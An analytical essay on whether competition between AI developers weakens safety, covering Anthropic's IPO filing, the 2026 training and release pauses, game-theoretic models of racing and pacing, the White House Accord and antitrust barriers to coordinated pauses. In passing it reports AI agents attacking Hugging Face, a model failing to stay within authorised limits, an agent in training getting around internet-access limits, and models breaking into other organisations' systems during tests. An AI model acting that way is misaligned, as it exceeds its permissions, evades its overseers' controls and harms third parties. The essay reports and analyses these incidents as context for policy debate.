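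Releasing a new model late would be expensive for Anthropic. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported. If its next model were a few months late, many customers would keep using the older one, but many of its largest customers have no long-term contract and could switch if a rival's model were better.

The warning is good evidence that Anthropic sees a conflict between safety and speed, but much weaker evidence that it has given up safety for speed, because safety measures can slow a company down only if it still has them. Companies also list almost every conceivable danger before they sell shares, as Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

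Anthropic also told investors the opposite, that it believes the market will reward companies that build reliable and safe AI, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, which drew on Reuters' review of a September draft. Each statement could be true of a different kind of safety. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it has less reason to pay extra for a small reduction in a risk that the whole world shares. If competition is making developers less careful, work on shared risks will probably shrink first. Tracking the budgets for each kind of work over several years would show whether it does.

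A commentator in the newsletter thezvi read the full October filing and concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. In this reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The commentator also thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. These are paraphrases, and a company addressing investors has reasons to sound less willing to give up profit than it is.

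As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors could cite that duty to defend an expensive pause, but it doesn't oblige them to order one.

Some of the pressure on safety described in the filing comes from the pace of AI progress rather than from rivals. Anthropic warned that because AI now contributes to its research, progress could run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A monopolist could have the same problem, but it could more easily pause while its safety work caught up, so competition would still make the problem worse.

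According to Reuters, in The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, the draft also gives a reason for moving ahead that would apply even without rivals. Anthropic argues that only AI can confront some of the threats AI poses, so making the technology safer requires making it more powerful. A company could believe this sincerely, but it is also convenient for one that earns most of its money from new models.

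### Calling for a slowdown and releasing a model

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS, Reuters described the release as a response to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's growth had just fallen to 45% for the quarter, from 145% in the previous one.

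Anthropic said there was no contradiction because its call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, and Opus 5.5 was not one of them. It thought existing safeguards would be inadequate for those future models. This is consistent with its policy, which promises delays only for highly capable models.

Competition's influence is therefore a reasonable inference here, but a company with no rivals would also have wanted to sell a finished model. Showing that GPT-6 Astra changed how carefully Anthropic worked would require knowing whether Anthropic spent less time testing Opus 5.5 than it had planned before Astra came out.

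Prices are much easier to study than safety decisions because anyone can compare the dates of price cuts. Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. If developers published how many days and how much staff time they spent testing each model, researchers could check whether testing changes in response to rivals' launches.

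Some Anthropic researchers have warned that the race between AI companies is dangerous. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September and wrote that the companies were rushing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, agreed with him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Their views deserve some weight because staff see decisions that outsiders don't. But as reported by Dagens PS, their warnings were about the race in general, and neither man pointed to a particular test that Anthropic had skipped because of a competitor. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of the public alarm was marketing ahead of the companies' share sales.

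### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that competition doesn't always override safety concerns. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it in late September because of concerns about safety, according to Dagens PS. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 only days earlier, so a company that cared only about competing would have been especially keen to respond with a new model.

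OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost an upgrade rather than its main product. According to Reuters, GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, and few businesses would want to give an agent like that access to their computers. OpenAI may have been protecting the public and its customers, as well as protecting itself from lawsuits.

OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic also suspended some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer, after admitting that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

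These pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so they are hard to count as pure restraint. In a passage quoted by Boston 25 News, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". A developer that carried on as usual after such an incident could expect more trouble from regulators. Engineers may also have needed to stop to find out what had gone wrong.

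The pauses could still have been expensive. By Gan's numbers, a two-week delay would cost a developer about 1.3% of its value, or $16 billion for OpenAI at its November valuation. That figure is far too high if the rest of the company kept working, or if OpenAI used the idle chips to serve customers. But if OpenAI thought the delay would cost close to that much, its decision to pause shows considerable concern about the danger, the consequences of another incident, or both.

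It is too early to tell how much shelving the release hurt OpenAI. By 28 October, thezvi was waiting for a version 6.2, which suggests that at least one close observer expected only a short delay. OpenAI's autumn funding round fell short of its first target. Investors may have worried about the missing model, but OpenAI's losses would explain their reluctance at least as well.

The companies did not cite competition as the cause of any of these pauses, and it would normally have discouraged them from pausing. It may instead affect how long a pause lasts. The delay will look like caution if OpenAI releases a successor that passes the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed. If OpenAI releases one soon after a rival's launch without solving the problem, competition will be the more likely explanation for the timing. A pause that began before any incident and continued while a rival pulled ahead would be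 better evidence that a company will hold back even at a competitive disadvantage than anything either company did in 2026.

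## Pledges and common rules among competitors

How much safety a developer gains by pausing while its rivals carry on depends on how they respond.

### What one developer can achieve alone

Gan calculated the effect of one developer's restraint in the three-developer model. With no limits, each developer uses half its compute for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. In the table, either one developer or all three accept a limit on that research, and any developer without a limit chooses the pace that suits it best.

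| Limit on capability research | Research by the two rivals if one developer accepts the limit | Probability of catastrophe if one accepts it | Probability of catastrophe if all accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% of compute | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% of compute | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% of compute | 46% | 68% | 52% |

A limit on one developer achieves 27% to 30% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound every developer. Even a developer that almost stops its research achieves a smaller reduction than a fairly mild common rule would. If the common rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best version would lower the probability to 47%.

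Most of the fall from 75% to 57% in the first row comes from the restrained developer's own models. If its rivals hadn't slowed down, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%.

By Gan's formulas, the developer that holds back cuts its chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 1%. It is more likely to escape a catastrophe, but its expected value still falls by roughly a fifth. Each rival's expected value more than doubles, because the rival gets both the lower risk and better odds of winning.

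Why would the rivals slow down at all? When one developer drops back, each of the others is more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But a further head start can also improve its odds by more than before, because a contest is most sensitive to speed when a developer's chance is close to even. If the restraint is slight, Gan's condition for the rivals to slow down can be written as

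p > (N − 2)/(N − 1)

where p is again the prize's share of the industry's value and N is the number of developers. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize has to be more than half of the industry's value, and with four, more than two thirds. If it is smaller, the rivals speed up. Gan's main example has three developers and a prize of exactly half, so a slight restraint gets no response, although the larger ones in the table do slow the rivals.

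Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that commitment devices, which make a promise hard to break, can improve welfare in some environments. Gan's condition suggests that a believable commitment is most likely to slow rivals when there are few of them and the prize is large. But Gan doubts that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would last, because each developer would still be tempted to speed up.

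Gan also describes a way to slow the race without a limit. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would make everyone's AI models more dangerous, including its own. In Gan's model, developers would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Any developer with a lead would also have to give it up.

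### When rivals can respond to one another

Each developer in Gan's model picks one pace and keeps it, so nobody can punish a rival for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Their model works as follows:

1. Each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is as fast as it can go. Its capability is the total of its progress so far.
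2. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is more than 0 and less than 1. It represents how capable AI can be before it outruns safety research and institutions.
3. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard may grow as the more capable firm gets further ahead of the threshold.
4. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.

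A firm that races raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. The firms are pacing if they both stay exactly at the threshold and advance at speed g. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant h, and r is the discount rate. Measured in years of current profit, each firm's future is then worth

- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace
- 1/(r + h − (α − β)) if both race

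Racing brings faster growth but adds the hazard. Both firms do better by pacing if h is above (1 − g)(α − β). Below that level, no agreement to pace forever can hold, because either firm would do better by racing, whatever the other did.

There is also a higher cutoff, at (1 − g)α. Below it, racing is the best response to a rival that always races. Above it, a firm that is ahead would slow down for a while even against such a rival, because avoiding the danger is worth more than the part of its lead it would lose. This cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone still suffers from its rival's progress.

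In an example with invented numbers, α is 40% a year, β is 30%, the discount rate is 15%, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. These values put the cutoffs at hazards of 5% and 20% a year.

| Hazard per year above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which can be an equilibrium | Longest secrecy at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10.0 | 12.5 | Racing only | None |
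| 6% | 10.0 | 9.1 | Racing or pacing | About 8 months |
| 10% | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing | About 3 years and 4 months |
| 25% | 10.0 | 3.3 | Pacing only | Any length |

The two middle rows resemble the stag hunt, because both firms prefer to pace together but neither will pace if it expects the other to race. Public promises can help by changing what each firm expects. Pacing can then last without a contract if each firm knows that breaking away would start a permanent race.

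Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety research advanced at three quarters of the firms' top speed, both cutoffs would halve, to 2.5% and 10%.

The "pacing only" result is less reassuring if the firms are already well above the threshold, because they then have to pause until safety catches up and face the hazard while they wait. In the example with a 10% hazard, two evenly matched firms would wait if the pause took less than about 3.2 years and would otherwise race. With a 6% hazard, that limit falls to about 11 months.

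### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

The last column of the table comes from a version of the model in which firms keep their new AI systems secret for a fixed time before release. A firm that is supposed to be pacing can race during that time without being caught. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead the rival can't close. With a 6% hazard, pacing is only slightly better than racing, so a little over eight months of secrecy is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

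In this version, secret models neither earn money nor create danger until they are released. The assumption about danger is doubtful. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 95% of the agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI research model. If internal models are dangerous, cheating is less attractive because a developer that cheats faces the danger before it earns anything, but its rival also faces the danger without knowing about it.

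Both firms in the model can also see exactly where the safety threshold is, but real developers disagree about how much their safety research can handle. One developer might think it was pacing while its rival thought it was cheating, and the rival might then start the race that both wanted to avoid.

### Promises to slow down or step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of a possible trigger, and left the details to later agreements.

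The leading developer would have less reason to neglect safety if it believed that its closest follower would help it rather than overtake it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to qualify for its help, and its investors have since paid tens of billions of dollars for shares whose value depends on OpenAI's success. As of December 2026, there was no public sign that OpenAI had invoked its promise to help a rival.

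Anthropic's offer in June 2026 was closer to the pacing strategy. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Verification is the difficult part. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused because, according to Felstead, none could be confident that the others would follow.

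The Hugging Face attack made executives more willing to talk about slowing down. Sam Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September came with a three-step plan, which Holland & Knight summarises:

- **Evaluators inside companies.** Independent evaluators, such as the research group METR, would get access like an employee's to a developer's systems and training. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.
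- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers would agree on common safety standards and limits. For instance, a model that could break into computer systems on its own might have to pass certain tests before its developer could continue. Limits could also cover training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.
- **Global coordination.** Governments, including undemocratic ones, would agree on limits and on inspections to check them.

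Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. It is unclear whether evaluators had this access at either company by December.

Fudenberg and Koh think such evaluators could help developers pace one another by revealing progress before release. This requires rivals to learn what the evaluator finds. An evaluator who reports only to the developer and the public on safety incidents might make the developer more careful, but the developer's rivals wouldn't learn whether it was secretly racing. Developers would be reluctant to share details of unreleased models, so the evaluator might report only whether a developer had stayed within an agreed limit.

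The second step had not produced a public agreement on speed by autumn. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks when Amodei published his plan, and were reportedly working on an industry standards body.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of protection. Each company promises controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems.

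The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model it therefore does not change the speed of the race, but it could lower the risk if the audits led developers to put more effort into safety.

If every developer raised the share of its compute that it spends on safety research from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, because developers would again respond to the lower danger by speeding up. They would spend the other 75% on capability research, leaving nothing for customers. Real developers need customers, so they couldn't put all their compute into research. With the same spending on safety and a common rule on capability research, the probability would be about 4%. The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

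Accounts from late October and November still described the accord as unenforceable. A government task force first met in late October to consider how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Nothing public suggests that the accord had gained penalties or a speed limit by December.

### When slowing down together is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output usually fall into this group, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

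The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes four versions, all of which start with tests for dangerous capabilities. The table shows Felstead's assessments of legal risk.

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
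| Developers agree to pause under set conditions | High, because a court could find the agreement illegal per se |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | More defensible, but one developer's failed test can still stop another's work |
| The law requires developers to test and pause | Largely gone, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

An effective pause needs firm commitments, notice to the other developers, verification and consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that the same features help prove that an illegal agreement exists. The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model might avoid this problem, because each firm only watches the other and responds. But real executives have met privately and publicly called for a slowdown, which makes it harder to show that they acted separately. By early November, a new lawsuit had accused leading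 developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

A court may not accept safety as a defence even if it applies the rule of reason. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an engineering association, which had banned competitive bidding because it said price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because most of the people at risk aren't their customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from states and customers.

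David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law already protects restrictions necessary to a legitimate collaboration. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his view and that of John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Bergmayer thinks the developers described their plan badly when they could have presented it as joint work on safety procedures that happened to delay some releases.

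Clubic also cites the case of European carmakers that worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A shared safety standard could similarly become the most that any AI developer does.

### The exemptions on offer

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. Amodei and Lehane may have meant different conversations, since sharing a security flaw carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to train the next model. By early October, AI companies had also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown,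 according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets courts judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting under the rule of reason. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the act offers only partial protection.

The Justice Department and the FTC could also explain what they would allow. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The research group ICLE recommended protecting research collaborations below a 25% market share. That threshold might exclude the leading developers, since Claude's share of the business market was already above 25% in April.

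Officials have pointed to their 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks as a model. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement covered technical warnings and didn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. Stanley Woodward, who was running its antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Companies can learn from such guidance what the agencies will do, but private plaintiffs and states can still sue.

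Whether a joint slowdown needed special protection was still an open question in mid-November, when contributors were asked about it for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

### Whom a common rule would protect

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few large companies write the rules under an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using the exemption as a pretext for a cartel.

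The leading developers would have commercial reasons to slow down together. Based on its compute spending in the first half of 2026, Anthropic could have freed about $3 billion of computing to serve customers by halving what it used for training, research and internal purposes. It could also have sold its existing models for longer before a rival made them obsolete.

A common rule also tends to keep developers in the order in which they started, which is part of its appeal to them in Gan's model. A newcomer hoping to overtake them would see this as a barrier. If the rule applied only to the most capable models, a small developer would be free to catch up, but it would have to slow down just as it became a serious competitor.

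Supporters can reply that protecting incumbents is an acceptable drawback if the danger is large. In Gan's main scenario, even a one-year delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 28 percentage points. If the danger is much smaller, or the delay doesn't produce better safety research, the critics' objection is stronger. Former FTC chair Lina Khan argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products, but those laws may not help much against a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to pay for the damage.

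Felstead wants a narrow exemption from competition law and opposes a general one. The exemption would have conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion. For example, it could let developers agree on tests and pauses but not on prices or customers, and an independent body could decide when a pause begins and ends.

Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability. It would need no antitrust exemption, so it would avoid the combination Ferguson finds most suspicious, although large companies would still lobby over its terms. Felstead thought such a law unlikely in the near term, and the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation on AI.
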